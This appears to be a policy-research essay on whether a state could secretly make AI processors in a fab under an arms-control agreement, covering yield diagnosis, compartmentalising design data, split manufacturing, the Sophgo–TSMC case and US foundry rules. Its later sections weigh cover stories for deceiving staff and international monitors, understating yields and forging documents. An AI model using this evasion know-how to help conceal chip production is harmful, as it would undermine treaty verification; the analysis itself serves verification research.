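Yield work draws on several kinds of knowledge. In the invented case, engineers could suspect several kinds of machine from the wafer maps alone, and the etching engineer could have pointed to the phone chip's healthy yield as evidence that his chamber was fine. They needed the layout to explain why only one product lost yield. Desineni and Pan list the information that foundry engineers can combine: the machine, chamber and wafer position, measurements and inspections during production, electrical tests, memory failure maps and scan diagnosis. They want a system that joins all of this with the design data.

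Much of the writing in favour of sharing data comes from companies that sell tools for it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Scan Diagnosis Should Be Part Of Every Fabless Company's Yield Playbook* (2026), for example, recommends software from Siemens, where its author works. Some problems can also be solved with less data. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (Idé and Miyaguchi, 2025) traces high defect densities to earlier process steps using the processing histories of real wafers. An analyst could presumably have found the worn chamber this way without opening the layout, but he would not have learned which pattern was failing, and so could not have suggested moving the lines apart.

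So if a fab stopped its departments from exchanging information, its engineers would solve some problems and miss others. But the departments mostly need to exchange geometric information, such as which die failed, at which coordinates, in which layer and beside which other shapes. In the invented case, the engineers looking for the cause didn't need to know that the processor multiplies matrices, who had ordered it or whether a treaty allowed it. They would have done the same work if the product had been a network switch with the same 50,000 pairs of lines.

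The ordinary chip industry already relies on this separation. In a 2017 article in the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Edy Susanto and colleagues describe the traditional arrangement, in which foundries fix the process and design companies handle the design. Semiconductor Engineering reports that even companies that design and make their own chips restrict sensitive data to those who need it. Both articles argue for closer cooperation, so the separation evidently has drawbacks, but fabs have produced chips this way for decades.

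Engineers can still learn more than their work requires. The diagnosis engineer needed to see only the wires around each suspected short, but her software had the whole layout loaded, which was enough to identify the product. A system like the one Desineni and Pan propose would give analysts the fullest view of a product, so it would be the worst choice for a fab with a covert purpose.

Diagnosing some failures also requires knowing what a circuit is supposed to do. Susanto and colleagues explain that foundries have laser microscopes that can examine a running chip, but seldom use them to look for design faults because they don't know, for instance, whether a suspect point inside the circuit should be at 0 or 1. When a single wire explains all the symptoms, tracing it through the layout is enough. In harder cases a designer has to help. She could hand over a list of correct values without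 explaining the chip, but she would have to understand the chip to know which values mattered.

### Problems that depend on the intended use

Unlike a short circuit, which is a fault in any product, a slow chip is a fault only if the product needs to be faster. Designers can often give the fab targets for **speed and power**, such as a clock rate and a maximum current. If the process can't meet both, whoever decides which target to relax has to know how the customer will use the chip. Engineers can make transistors switch faster, but this increases leakage, the current that flows even when a transistor is off. Leakage matters a great deal in a phone, which runs on a battery and is idle most of the day. A data-centre processor is busy most of the time, so its buyer may accept more leakage in return for speed. According to Semiconductor Engineering, new products can miss their targets or take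 longer to reach production without shared data.

The intended use also determines which damaged chips are worth keeping. Designers of large AI processors commonly include more copies of the arithmetic block than the finished product needs. A die with one broken copy can then be sold with that copy switched off, so more dies are usable than the yield formulas suggest. The test engineer has to know which blocks are interchangeable and how many the product can lose. At CERN, Eberwein and colleagues found that they could burn away many of the shorts by passing enough current through them. Of the sensor sections with at least one short, 89 per cent then worked within specification. They established this by operating the sensor and checking its pixels, which required knowing what it was meant to do.

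**Heat** is hard to separate from a chip's use because it depends on which parts are busy at the same time. The scan test doesn't reproduce a long AI calculation, so a chip can pass it and still fail when thousands of arithmetic units run together for hours. To find such a fault, engineers have to run realistic software on a finished chip with realistic cooling. Some faults appear only after delivery. One company told Semiconductor Engineering that data centres trace failures back to the factory by comparing a system's behaviour with the production data. To do the same, a covert producer would need somebody to connect the fab's records with those of the secret data centre.

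Packaging raises the cost of getting these questions wrong. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the Ascend 950 die has a yield of 45 per cent. If a plant packaged untested dies in pairs, both would work in only about 20 per cent of packages, and the plant would waste a good die and the memory in most of the others. It therefore needs reliable test results for every die before assembly. Assembly can also introduce faults. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) estimates the total yield of an ordinary chip by multiplying the yields of the wafer, die, packaging and test, but describes this method as too simple for a package with several dies.

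When a finished package fails, the fault may be in a processor die, the memory, or the connections between them. Arpan Bhattacherjee of Nvidia and Arshdeep Singh of Synopsys write in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) that keeping confidential design data in separate stores makes the fault harder to find, because engineers can't follow a signal from one part to the next. Joe Kwan of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, told the industry association SEMI that a product's owner should form a team of chip designers, packaging engineers and process engineers. A covert producer could keep such a team small, but its members would have to know that they were building an AI processor.

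## Methods for raising yield without showing the product

Fabless companies want foundries to fix defects in their chips without learning enough to copy the chips, so the industry has developed several ways to work on a product while seeing only part or none of it. A covert producer could use the same methods, but they might hide a chip's purpose less well than they protect its design, because an engineer can recognise an AI processor from a rough picture, while a thief needs nearly the whole circuit to copy it.

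### What a fabless company gives a foundry

A foundry can manufacture a chip from its layout file alone. Suri and Kardach (2014) explain in their US patent, *Method to transfer failure analysis-specific data between design houses and fab's/FA labs*, that this file contains the shapes on each layer but not the names of wires and circuit blocks or how the blocks fit together. The fabless company can withhold this information, along with the circuit diagrams and the code that describes what the circuit should do.

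Data also goes from the foundry to the customer. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the two companies typically decide in their contract how much to share, and that foundries may pass on electrical measurements from each wafer. Eli Roth of Teradyne, which makes test equipment, told the magazine that companies guard chip data most closely, then wafer process data, and data about the health of their machines least. Some reduce their data to a health score. If a tester's score drops from 95 per cent, an engineer knows the tester will soon need maintenance, whatever chip it has been testing.

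Machine data can be useful without product data. Sal Dilorio, a consultant, told Semiconductor Engineering about six chip companies that shared maintenance records with the maker of their etching machines. The agreement covered only those machines and led to an upgrade that eliminated most of their downtime.

To help a foundry find a defect in a chip, the fabless company has to release a little more information. In Suri and Kardach's method, the company keeps a database that matches each name in the design to a position on the chip. Diagnosis software lists the components that may have failed, and the company looks up their positions and shapes, replaces their names with generic ones such as "inst0", and sends the result to the foundry. The foundry's engineers lay these shapes over their own copy of the layout and follow the wires from one logic gate to the next. They can see how the gates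 connect but not how the designers grouped them into larger units. According to the patent, this is enough to locate a defect.

An outside laboratory can work with even less information. The fabless company can send it a file containing only the chip's outline, a distinctive shape near each corner, and the suspect wires and components. The analysts use the corner shapes to line up the file with the real chip, and a note in the file can mark where to cut a wire. But they also have the chip itself and could look at all of it under a microscope.

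Hiding a design from someone who has the whole layout file is much harder. In *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, Perez and Pagliarini (2020) consider it trivial for a foundry to turn a layout back into a list of gates and connections, since the foundry often supplied the standard gates. A covert producer would therefore have to keep the full file within the mask and layout correction group and treat everyone else in the fab like an outside laboratory.

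### Failure analysis on a closed layout

Some companies already restrict what their failure analysts can see. In *Automated nets extraction for digital logic physical failure analysis on IP-secure products*, Ngow, Goh and colleagues (2020) write that only certain privileged staff can open the layouts of confidential products, and that failure analysts generally can't. A test may point to a particular wire, but without the layout the analysts don't know where the wire runs or which layer to search for the damage.

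Ngow and colleagues wrote software that opens the layout on the analyst's behalf, using Avalon, a Synopsys program that displays chip layouts. The software converts the layout into Avalon's format, sends Avalon commands to trace the suspect wires, and saves pictures of them in several preset frame sizes. The analyst gets only the pictures. Ngow and colleagues report that this provides the relevant images while keeping the layout confidential.

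Pictures that cover a larger area reveal more about the chip. A frame 20 micrometres across covers about a millionth of a 4.0 cm² die, such as the Ascend 950's, so an analyst who looked at a thousand of these frames would see only 0.1 per cent of the chip. But some wires are much longer than 20 micrometres, and showing them whole requires a larger frame. A frame 1 millimetre across covers 0.25 per cent of the die, which might be enough to show a row of identical arithmetic blocks. A covert producer would therefore want to limit the frame size and show a long wire in several frames.

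Such limits would slow down difficult cases. *Automated Multi-level Circuit Net Trace for Hotspot Analysis* (2019) describes tracing wires through the layout as a standard way to explain unexpected hot spots on a failing chip, and presents a tool that follows the wires beyond the first transistors they reach, because the cause can lie further along the circuit. An analyst with a fixed set of pictures would have to request more whenever the trace left the frame. The delay would be short if software handled the request, but much longer if one of a few trusted employees had to approve it.

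### Test chips

Engineers can also improve a process with no product present. A test chip contains many copies of simple structures, each of which makes one kind of fault easy to measure. For example, two metal combs can interlock without touching, so any current between them means there is a short circuit. Engineers use a long, winding metal line to detect breaks in the wiring, and a chain of thousands of vertical connections to detect broken links between layers. When logic gates are joined in a ring, they switch on and off repeatedly, at a rate that shows how fast the transistors are.

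Many test chips also include a large block of memory. Each memory cell has its own address, so a failed test shows almost exactly where the defect is. Engineers can then cut into the chip at that spot without any design data from a customer. They can use all these structures to reduce the defect density of a new process before they have a product to make.

But test structures can't reveal systematic defects in patterns they don't contain, and the yield loss can be large. Suppose an AI processor has 2 million copies of some arrangement of wires, and each copy has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing. Each die then has 0.2 of these faults on average, which ruins about 18 per cent of the dies that would otherwise work (1 − exp(−0.2)).

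Including a few copies of the arrangement on a test chip would hardly help. If each test chip had 1,000 copies and each wafer held 100 test chips, engineers would see about one failure in every 100 wafers, which they could easily blame on a stray particle. To expect one failure per wafer, they would need 100,000 copies on each chip and would have to know in advance that this arrangement was worth copying.

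A covert producer could partly solve this problem. The few engineers with access to the secret layout could find its most common and most tightly packed arrangements of shapes and scatter copies of them across a test chip. The yield engineers could then work on the product's shapes without seeing the product. Larger copied pieces would reveal more faults, but a test chip containing whole arithmetic blocks would begin to look like an AI processor. A collection of small pieces also cannot reproduce problems that arise only when the entire processor is running, such as overheating.

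A lawful phone chip from the same production line could serve as a second test vehicle. It has far more varied circuits than a typical test chip, and the fab can sell it. It would still miss any pattern that occurs only in the AI processor.

### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, one fab makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring and another adds the remaining wiring, so neither needs the complete layout. Perez and Pagliarini trace the idea to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities sent to DARPA, the US military's research agency, in about 2006. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later supported it through the Trusted Integrated Chips programme. IARPA wanted to let American chip designers use the best commercial fabs while protecting their designs.

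Several teams built working chips. Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon measured 130 nm test chips split after the first metal layer, and reported negligible penalties in speed and area compared with making the whole chip at one foundry (*Building trusted ICs using split fabrication*, 2014). Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013) lists the other projects, including a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) from Cornell University. The programme was then moving to 65 nm, with 28 nm planned next. Perez and Pagliarini cite three demonstrations with almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5 per cent.

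Cornell's choice of chip suggests another way to hide a purpose. The user of an FPGA decides what its circuits do after it leaves the factory, so its layout doesn't reveal its eventual use. A state could make FPGAs openly and run AI on them, but an FPGA would do far fewer calculations than a dedicated AI processor with the same area of silicon.

The demonstrations used much older technology than today's AI chips. On an advanced chip, it would be harder to join the two halves. The wires at the top of the unfinished wafer have to be wide enough for the second fab to land its vertical connections on them. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic condition as

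W ≥ V + 2E

where W is the minimum width of the first fab's wires, V is the minimum width of the second fab's connections, and E is the margin that the second fab needs on each side. An older fab has larger values of V and E, so it can take over only where the wires are wide. A fab that took over at the Kirin 9030's lowest wiring layer, with its pitch of 32.5 nanometres, would have to be almost as advanced as the one that made the transistors.

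The producer could split the chip higher up, where the wires are wider, but the first fab would then see more of the connections. A low split also complicates the memory blocks, which typically use four or five metal layers. Designers would have to redo any block that crossed the split, and AI processors contain a lot of memory. Perez and Pagliarini also point out that few foundries have compatible processes and are willing to work together. A government that controlled both fabs could order them to cooperate, but that wouldn't make their processes compatible.

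Splitting production between two fabs would also make yield learning harder. The first fab can measure its transistors on test structures, but nobody can fully test the processor until the second fab finishes the wiring. If a chip then fails, the fault may lie in either fab's work. The engineers who diagnose it need data from both fabs, so they would see what the split was supposed to hide.

Researchers have also tried to work out the missing connections from the first fab's half. Design software usually places connected gates close together to save wire, so an attacker can join each loose end to the nearest suitable one. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, recovered an average of 96 per cent of the connections in a set of small circuits. Later attacks used more clues, such as the direction of the cut wires and the load each gate could drive. The table gives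 some of the results that Perez and Pagliarini collected. The researchers didn't all split their circuits at the same layer, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Method of attack | Gates in the circuit | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest loose end | 6 | 100% |
| Nearest loose end | 3,513 | 94% |
| Nearest loose end, circuit not divided into blocks | 3,513 | 42% |
| Nearest loose end, circuit not divided into blocks | 94,249 | Less than 1% |
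| Several clues combined | 3,513 | 93% |
| Several clues combined | 94,249 | 17% |
| Position of the gates | 847,000 | 5.5% |
| Machine learning | 847,000 | 2.6% |

The attacks recovered much less from large circuits, and an AI processor is far larger than any of these. On the circuit with 847,000 gates, one method still produced shortlists that included the correct connection 82 per cent of the time.

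Another kind of attack searches for a way to connect the missing wires that makes the circuit behave correctly. In tests on circuits of up to 94,249 gates, it found circuits logically equivalent to the originals. But such attacks generally require a working chip for comparison, which staff at the first fab would not normally have.

These results are encouraging for a company that fears copying, but they matter less to a covert producer. Even if an engineer at the first fab couldn't recover any hidden connections, the transistor layers would show her the die size, memory areas and repeated blocks that identify an AI processor. The repetition might also help her work out the wiring, since a connection she found in one block would probably be the same in all the others.

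*A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) describes a simpler alternative, in which designers divide a chip into two parts to integrate later. This avoids the difficulty of passing unfinished wafers between fabs. AI processors often consist of several dies anyway, so a state could have one fab make the arithmetic dies and another make the communication dies. The second fab's staff would learn much less about the product, but the arithmetic dies would be as recognisable as before.

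### Disguising layout data

Some companies use machine learning to predict lithographic hotspots, the places in a layout likely to print badly. The models learn from small black-and-white images of layouts, which chip designers are reluctant to share. *PRICING* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for designers to disguise the images before sharing them. One neural network scrambles each image and another removes most of what is left, so the result looks like random dots.

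To keep the dots useful, the researchers train two more networks at the same time. One predicts hotspots from the disguised image, with an error of Lₜ, and the other is trained to reconstruct the original, with an error of Lₐ. Training adjusts the disguise to minimise Lₜ − Lₐ, which favours images that allow good hotspot predictions but make the original hard to reconstruct. Meanwhile, the reconstructing network keeps learning to reduce Lₐ, so the disguise has to withstand better attempts at reconstruction as training continues.

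Chang's doctoral dissertation at Duke University, *Advancing ML for EDA* (2025), compares models trained on disguised images with models trained on the originals. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hotspot above a randomly chosen harmless pattern, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Chang tested two types of model on two ways of dividing the data. On circuits from the companies that had supplied the images, the disguise lowered the score from 0.996 to 0.942 in the worst case. In the best case, the score hardly changed (0.987 with the originals, 0.988 with the disguise).

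Models trained on the disguised data did better than those trained on the originals in all four comparisons on circuits from a source that had supplied no images. Chang suggests that the disguise stopped the models from memorising details that didn't apply elsewhere. However, the models trained on the originals scored only 0.58 to 0.67 on these circuits, so they were not hard to beat. The 48 per cent improvement that Chang and colleagues highlight is over a model trained on a limited set of originals, which scored 0.58.

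The disguise also withstood a strong attack, in which Chang gave the attacker original images and their disguised versions to learn from. The attacker's reconstructions of other images were blurred and unrecognisable.

A covert producer could use this method to let outside programmers build a hotspot detector for its secret chip. *Intelligent Electronic Design Automation through Machine Learning Methods*, another Duke dissertation, has the same aim but uses federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own computers without handing over its data. Neither method would add much secrecy inside the fab, because even an undisguised image of a few lines reveals almost nothing about a chip's purpose, and the engineer correcting a hotspot needs to see the real shapes.

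### AI software for yield analysis

AI software can now do some of the work that used to require several specialists. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes an assistant built for the chipmaker Infineon that plans its own searches of past cases and internal documents, uses image analysis tools and writes an answer for the engineer. *SemiFA* (2026) uses several AI agents to produce a complete failure analysis report, and includes data from the manufacturing equipment in its search for the cause. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) reports that AI agents monitoring important fab equipment at Intel found anomalies 30 per cent faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in a single case. Ranjan Chatterjee of PDF Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering that agents will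 reduce the expertise needed to run these operations. The main benefit for a covert producer would be that software, instead of people, could combine the data. A system on a locked server could hold the full layout, the test results and the equipment records, and could give one engineer instructions on where to cut a die and another on which part to replace, without either needing to know what the chip was. The state could then do without many of the diagnosis and integration engineers who would otherwise learn the most about the product. It would still need a few trusted people to set up the system, give it the secret design and check its conclusions, and they would know what the fab was making.

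## Cover stories compared with what staff would see

AI software could do much of the diagnosis, but most of the fab's staff would still work with the wafers and notice details such as line widths and die size. If the state told them nothing about a code-named product, they would start to guess. A cover story gives them an answer before they start guessing, but it has to match what each of them measures at work and explain why the plant is making so many wafers.

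### How many wafers a cover story has to explain

Analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022. Suppose a state wants to make 1 million H100-equivalents in secret within a year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million.

Suppose also that the secret chip is like the Ascend 950. Each package then has about half the computing power of an H100 and contains two dies of 4.0 square centimetres. A wafer holds about 143 of these dies, and at 0.2 defects per square centimetre 45 per cent of them work. The state therefore needs:

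- 1,000,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000,000 packages
- 2,000,000 × 2 = 4,000,000 working dies
- 4,000,000 ÷ (143 × 0.45) ≈ 62,000 wafers

The plant would need about 5,200 wafers a month, or seven lots a day. This number depends heavily on yield. It would be about 3,500 at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and about 7,800 at 0.3.

Packaging losses increase the number of wafers needed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that about 75 per cent of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips survived packaging. At that rate, the requirement rises from 5,200 wafers a month to 6,900.

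A large chip industry could make the covert wafers without their number standing out. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates that SMIC will be able to make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. The covert wafers would take up about 9 per cent of the 2026 capacity, or 12 per cent with packaging losses. Their number would not stand out in an older-generation plant either. Bosch's sensor fab in Reutlingen starts about 46 lots a day, which would be about 35,000 wafers a month if every lot were full, although its wafers are smaller.

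The memory is harder to explain than the wafers. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory by September 2025, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Two million packages with eight stacks each would need 16 million, more than the whole stockpile. A covert producer might do better to use the slower memory found in phones, as Huawei probably does in the Ascend 950PR. Phone memory would also look less suspicious to the people who buy and mount it.

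### What each story could protect

The table shows how four cover stories would affect the five secrets.

| Cover story | Process generation | Product | Volume | Customer | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older-generation commercial chips | Hidden only from staff who see neither dimensions nor the list of steps | Hidden from the same staff | Looks normal | Hidden | Hidden from those who believe the story |
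| Military chips | Visible | Hidden from some staff | Looks far too high for weapons | Staff know it is the state | Easy to suspect |
| Civilian chip of similar size | Visible, but has a lawful explanation | Hidden from most staff | Plausible for graphics chips | Hidden | Hidden from those who believe the story |
| AI chips said to be lawful | Visible | Visible | Visible to planners, who don't know the lawful limit | Can be hidden | Hidden |

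### Older-generation commercial chips

The state could tell its staff that they are making 28 nm chips for cars or household appliances. An agreement on AI chips would probably not restrict these chips, and carmakers buy enough of them to explain an output of 5,200 wafers a month.

The machines would also fit the cover story. Patel and colleagues note that ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machines, which China may still buy, can make 7 nm-class chips. Fabs use machines of the same general type for 28 nm, so a visitor who recognised the model would learn little about which chips the fab was making. Operators who see only a lot number and the next step could believe the cover story for years.

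Process engineers could not be kept ignorant of the covert purpose. The finest wiring on a 28 nm chip has a pitch of roughly 90 nanometres, which the fab's lithography machines can print in one exposure. The secret chip has lines about 32 nanometres apart, which require extra rounds of deposition and etching. The lithography, etching, deposition and integration engineers would all see steps that a 28 nm chip does not need. A planner might also notice, because wafers that go through more steps spend longer in the plant.

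To maintain the cover story, the state would have to falsify the measurements, for instance by having the software multiply every dimension on the screen by three. But the engineers use those dimensions to set exposure doses, film thicknesses and etching times, and they could not make the chip work with false ones. The story therefore fails with the people the fab most depends on, and is useful mainly for deceiving suppliers, neighbours and staff outside the process areas.

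A state could make the story partly true by building its AI chips at 28 nm. A 28 nm chip has very roughly an eighth as many transistors per square millimetre as one made on SMIC's N+3 process, so the same number of transistors would need about eight times as much silicon. Older processes usually have fewer defects, and at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would yield 96 working dies of 4.0 square centimetres each. Making 32 million of these dies a year would take about 330,000 wafers, or 28,000 a month. The real number would be higher, because older transistors are also slower. Process engineers would see nothing that contradicted the story, but inspection and packaging engineers would wonder why a car chip was so large. The finished chips would also use far more electricity for the same work.

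### Military chips

Staff who believe they are making parts for weapons expect locked doors, code names and unanswered questions. The weapons story also appeals to patriotism and, unlike the commercial stories, lets the state admit that the product is secret.

The weakness of a military cover story is the production volume. If a guided missile needed two of the packages, 2 million packages a year would be enough for a million missiles, far more than any country builds. Small attack drones come closer, since countries at war have made them by the million. But a drone's battery could not power a chip that draws hundreds of watts, so a drone processor would be closer in size to a phone chip. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields about 340 working dies the size of the Kirin 9030. Four million drones with one chip each would therefore need fewer than 12,000 wafers a year, or about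 1,000 a month. A planner who had heard that the chips were for drones would have reason to question why the factory was processing another 4,200 wafers a month.

Test engineers would find different contradictions. Military chips commonly have to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius and survive vibration, while a data-centre processor sits in a cooled rack. The state could add a cold test and some vibration limits to the specifications, and officers could visit to inspect the results. It could not easily explain the power consumption, because at 500 watts each, 2 million packages would draw a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

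One kind of military customer, a data centre for breaking codes, designing weapons or running military AI, would need chips like these in such numbers. This cover story fits everything the staff can see, including the memory and the package size. However, it is better for keeping staff silent than for keeping them ignorant, because they would know they were making AI processors in secret. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an engineer who reads the news could work out the rest. She might approve of what her country was doing and say nothing, but she would then be an accomplice.

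### A civilian chip of similar size

A cover story about a large civilian chip would match what process engineers can measure but be false about the chip's function. Graphics chips, server processors and network switches can all have big dies and fine wiring, so lithography, inspection and integration engineers would see nothing in their measurements that contradicts the story.

**Graphics chips** make the best cover for the layout. They contain many copies of the same arithmetic block and draw a lot of power, and recent ones include circuits for multiplying matrices. People buy tens of millions of graphics cards worldwide each year, so 2 million would be a plausible output for a national champion trying to break into the market.

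A layout engineer would have to notice that the design lacks the circuits a graphics chip needs to send a picture to a screen, decode video and turn triangles into pixels. An AI processor needs none of them, but the state could add a working block of these circuits as a decoy. If the block enlarged the die by 5 per cent, from 4.0 to 4.2 square centimetres, a wafer would hold about 136 dies and the yield would drop to 43 per cent. The plant would get about 59 working dies per wafer instead of 64, a loss of about 9 per cent. That is a moderate loss in exchange for fooling the people with the best view of the design, though the designers would still know the chip's real purpose.

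The test engineers would need a test program for the decoy, with believable limits. The packaging engineers would see two large dies side by side, which is unusual in a gaming card. If they also saw high-bandwidth memory, few of them would believe the card was for gaming. Anyone in the plant could look for the card in shops. The state might explain its absence by saying that it was for export, or for film studios and online gaming services that keep their graphics chips in data centres.

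**Server processors** avoid the problem with shops because private buyers rarely see them. They are often built from several dies and use ordinary memory outside the package. Planners, inspectors and packaging engineers might accept this story more readily than the one about graphics. It fits less well with what layout engineers would see, since a server processor has a few dozen complicated cores with large memories between them, while an AI processor consists mostly of arithmetic circuits.

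Network switch chips also draw a lot of power, but much of their area goes to circuits for moving and storing data, and they sell in smaller numbers than graphics chips. Bitcoin mining would explain the many copies of one arithmetic block and a huge order from an obscure customer. But mining chips are usually far smaller than 4.0 square centimetres, so staff would see from the die map that the story was false.

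The state has to tell all the engineers the same cover story, because the layout and packaging engineers eat in the same canteen and the yield engineer has to talk to both. The graphics chip with ordinary memory is therefore probably the best of these stories.

Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made switches and a data-centre processor for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies. If so, the products were what they appeared to be, and only the customer's identity was false.

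### AI chips said to be lawful

In the last cover story, staff are told that the plant makes AI chips, which is true, and that the state has declared them, which is false. No measurement on the wafer can disprove this story. Nobody has to disguise the layout, the memory or the package, and the engineers can work on yield with full access to the design.

The state would hardly have to fake anything on the factory floor at a plant that international monitors already visit, and the presence of real monitors would make the cover story more convincing. If such a plant made 15,000 wafers of AI chips a month for its declared customers, adding 5,200 would raise its output by about a third, which the planner would take for a busy year.

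The state could also hide the extra chips by understating the yield. If 45 per cent of the dies worked and it declared only 30 per cent, it would have about 21 undeclared dies from every wafer. Collecting 4 million a year would take about 186,000 wafers, or 15,500 a month. Planners would report the correct number of wafers, and only staff who knew the real yield, including those in test and packaging, would have a figure that disagreed with the declaration.

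Some documents would still have to be false. The plant might need registration numbers for the extra chips and a delivery address at a data centre that appeared to be registered. Shipping staff could notice that some of the output left without the monitors' seals. If the agreement made declared totals public, a planner could compare them with her own figures, so the state would want to spread the extra wafers over several fabs. If three plants each made 1,700 extra wafers a month, no planner would know the national total.

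This story is much weaker at an undeclared plant, because employees would expect to meet a monitor eventually. The state could show them a forged certificate or hire actors to pose as monitors in the clean room, but this would work only if no employee knew what a real inspection looked like.

### The Sophgo case

The closest real test of a cover story in chipmaking is Sophgo's order with TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC made the main processor die of Huawei's original Ascend 910 from 2019 until September 2020, and stopped after US restrictions cut Huawei off. Sophgo was founded in 2020. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* describes it as a spin-off from Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin-mining machines, and notes that it was not on the US restricted list when it ordered the chip.

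The discovery came when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a finished Huawei Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a die that TSMC had made, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Shilov, in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*, writes that the chip closely resembled the processor TSMC had once made for Huawei. Others had reported that SMIC was the manufacturer. TechInsights could identify the foundry, but identifying the customer required information about TSMC's orders. Reuters' sources provided this, saying that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the teardown.

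TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and, according to Clarke, said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report showing that it was not involved. Taipei Times reported that the US government nonetheless put Sophgo on its restricted list in January 2025, together with PowerAir, a Singapore company that the South China Morning Post had linked to the affair.

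Estimates of how many of the dies TSMC made are fairly close. Government officials told CSIS that it made more than 2 million. Lennart Heim estimates nearly 3 million over several years, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million and consider this stockpile the main reason Huawei could ship 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was forecast to ship 805,000 in 2025.

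The later Ascend 910C appears to have two processor dies made by TSMC. Epoch AI describes two dies in each 910C and cites a teardown that found TSMC's dies inside. Tom's Hardware disputed part of the CSIS account, arguing that the 910C had only one die and that TSMC had not made it, but the site's own later article, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*, also describes a 910C with two dies.

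The order was about as large as the covert programme in the volume example. A wafer holds about 80 dies of 6.65 square centimetres, so 2.9 million dies would have taken about 36,000 wafers if every die had been usable. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, with no way to use damaged dies, the order would have taken about 71,000 wafers. TSMC's staff processed tens of thousands of wafers of a large AI die for a little-known customer, and there is no published account of a warning from inside the company before the teardown.

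It is not known whether any engineers suspected something. TSMC stated in its annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. Tom's Hardware goes further, saying that TSMC can at no point determine who developed a chip. Before making the masks, TSMC checks that the layout file meets the design rules for the process, but this check only shows whether the fab can print the chip, not where the chip is going. However, TSMC had made a very similar die before. If it still had the old file, an engineer could have seen the resemblance by overlaying the two layouts. The published accounts don't establish whether TSMC had kept the file, whether anyone made the comparison, or whether the same people worked on both orders, and they don't quote any engineers. Staff may have noticed nothing, or they may have noticed and assumed that someone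 in the legal department had checked.

Nobody in this case had to hide what the chip was, because Sophgo developed AI chips and would naturally order an AI processor. The false part was the customer's name, which few people in a fab need to know and none can learn by measuring the chips. The case is therefore good evidence that a cover story about lawful AI chips can survive large-scale production, but hardly any evidence that a story disguising an AI chip as something else could. Unlike Huawei, a state could also keep the finished chips in guarded data centres, so that no teardown laboratory could buy one.

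Claims Journal reported that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, and that a fine of that size would be rare. The US had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking machines that had gone to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in the history of the agency responsible, so TSMC cannot have paid anything near $1 billion by then.

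### The US foundry due diligence rule

That agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. In January 2025 it changed the rules so that a foundry could no longer rely so heavily on its customer's description of a chip. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that customers could misstate what their chips could do, that a foundry's contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, and that even with the file it could struggle to judge performance. TSMC had an interest in claiming that it saw little, but BIS had none, so BIS's agreement makes the claim more credible.

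BIS, however, was concerned with a narrower task than recognising an AI processor, because a foundry had to decide whether a chip exceeded a legal performance limit. Performance depends on details such as clock speed and the number of dies in the finished package, so a layout engineer could be sure that a chip was an AI processor and still not know whether it exceeded the limit.

An earlier warning sign applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company combine it with others. The Ascend 950 shows how this might work. Epoch AI gives a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 process, so a 400-square-millimetre die has at most about 45 billion transistors, and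 two in one package have up to about 90 billion.

The 2025 rule therefore starts from facts that are harder to misrepresent. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and needs a licence to export it unless the presumption is overcome. It knows the process generation because it runs the process. There were originally three ways to overcome the presumption:

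- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries could qualify for a time if they gave the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry had to pass on to BIS every quarter.
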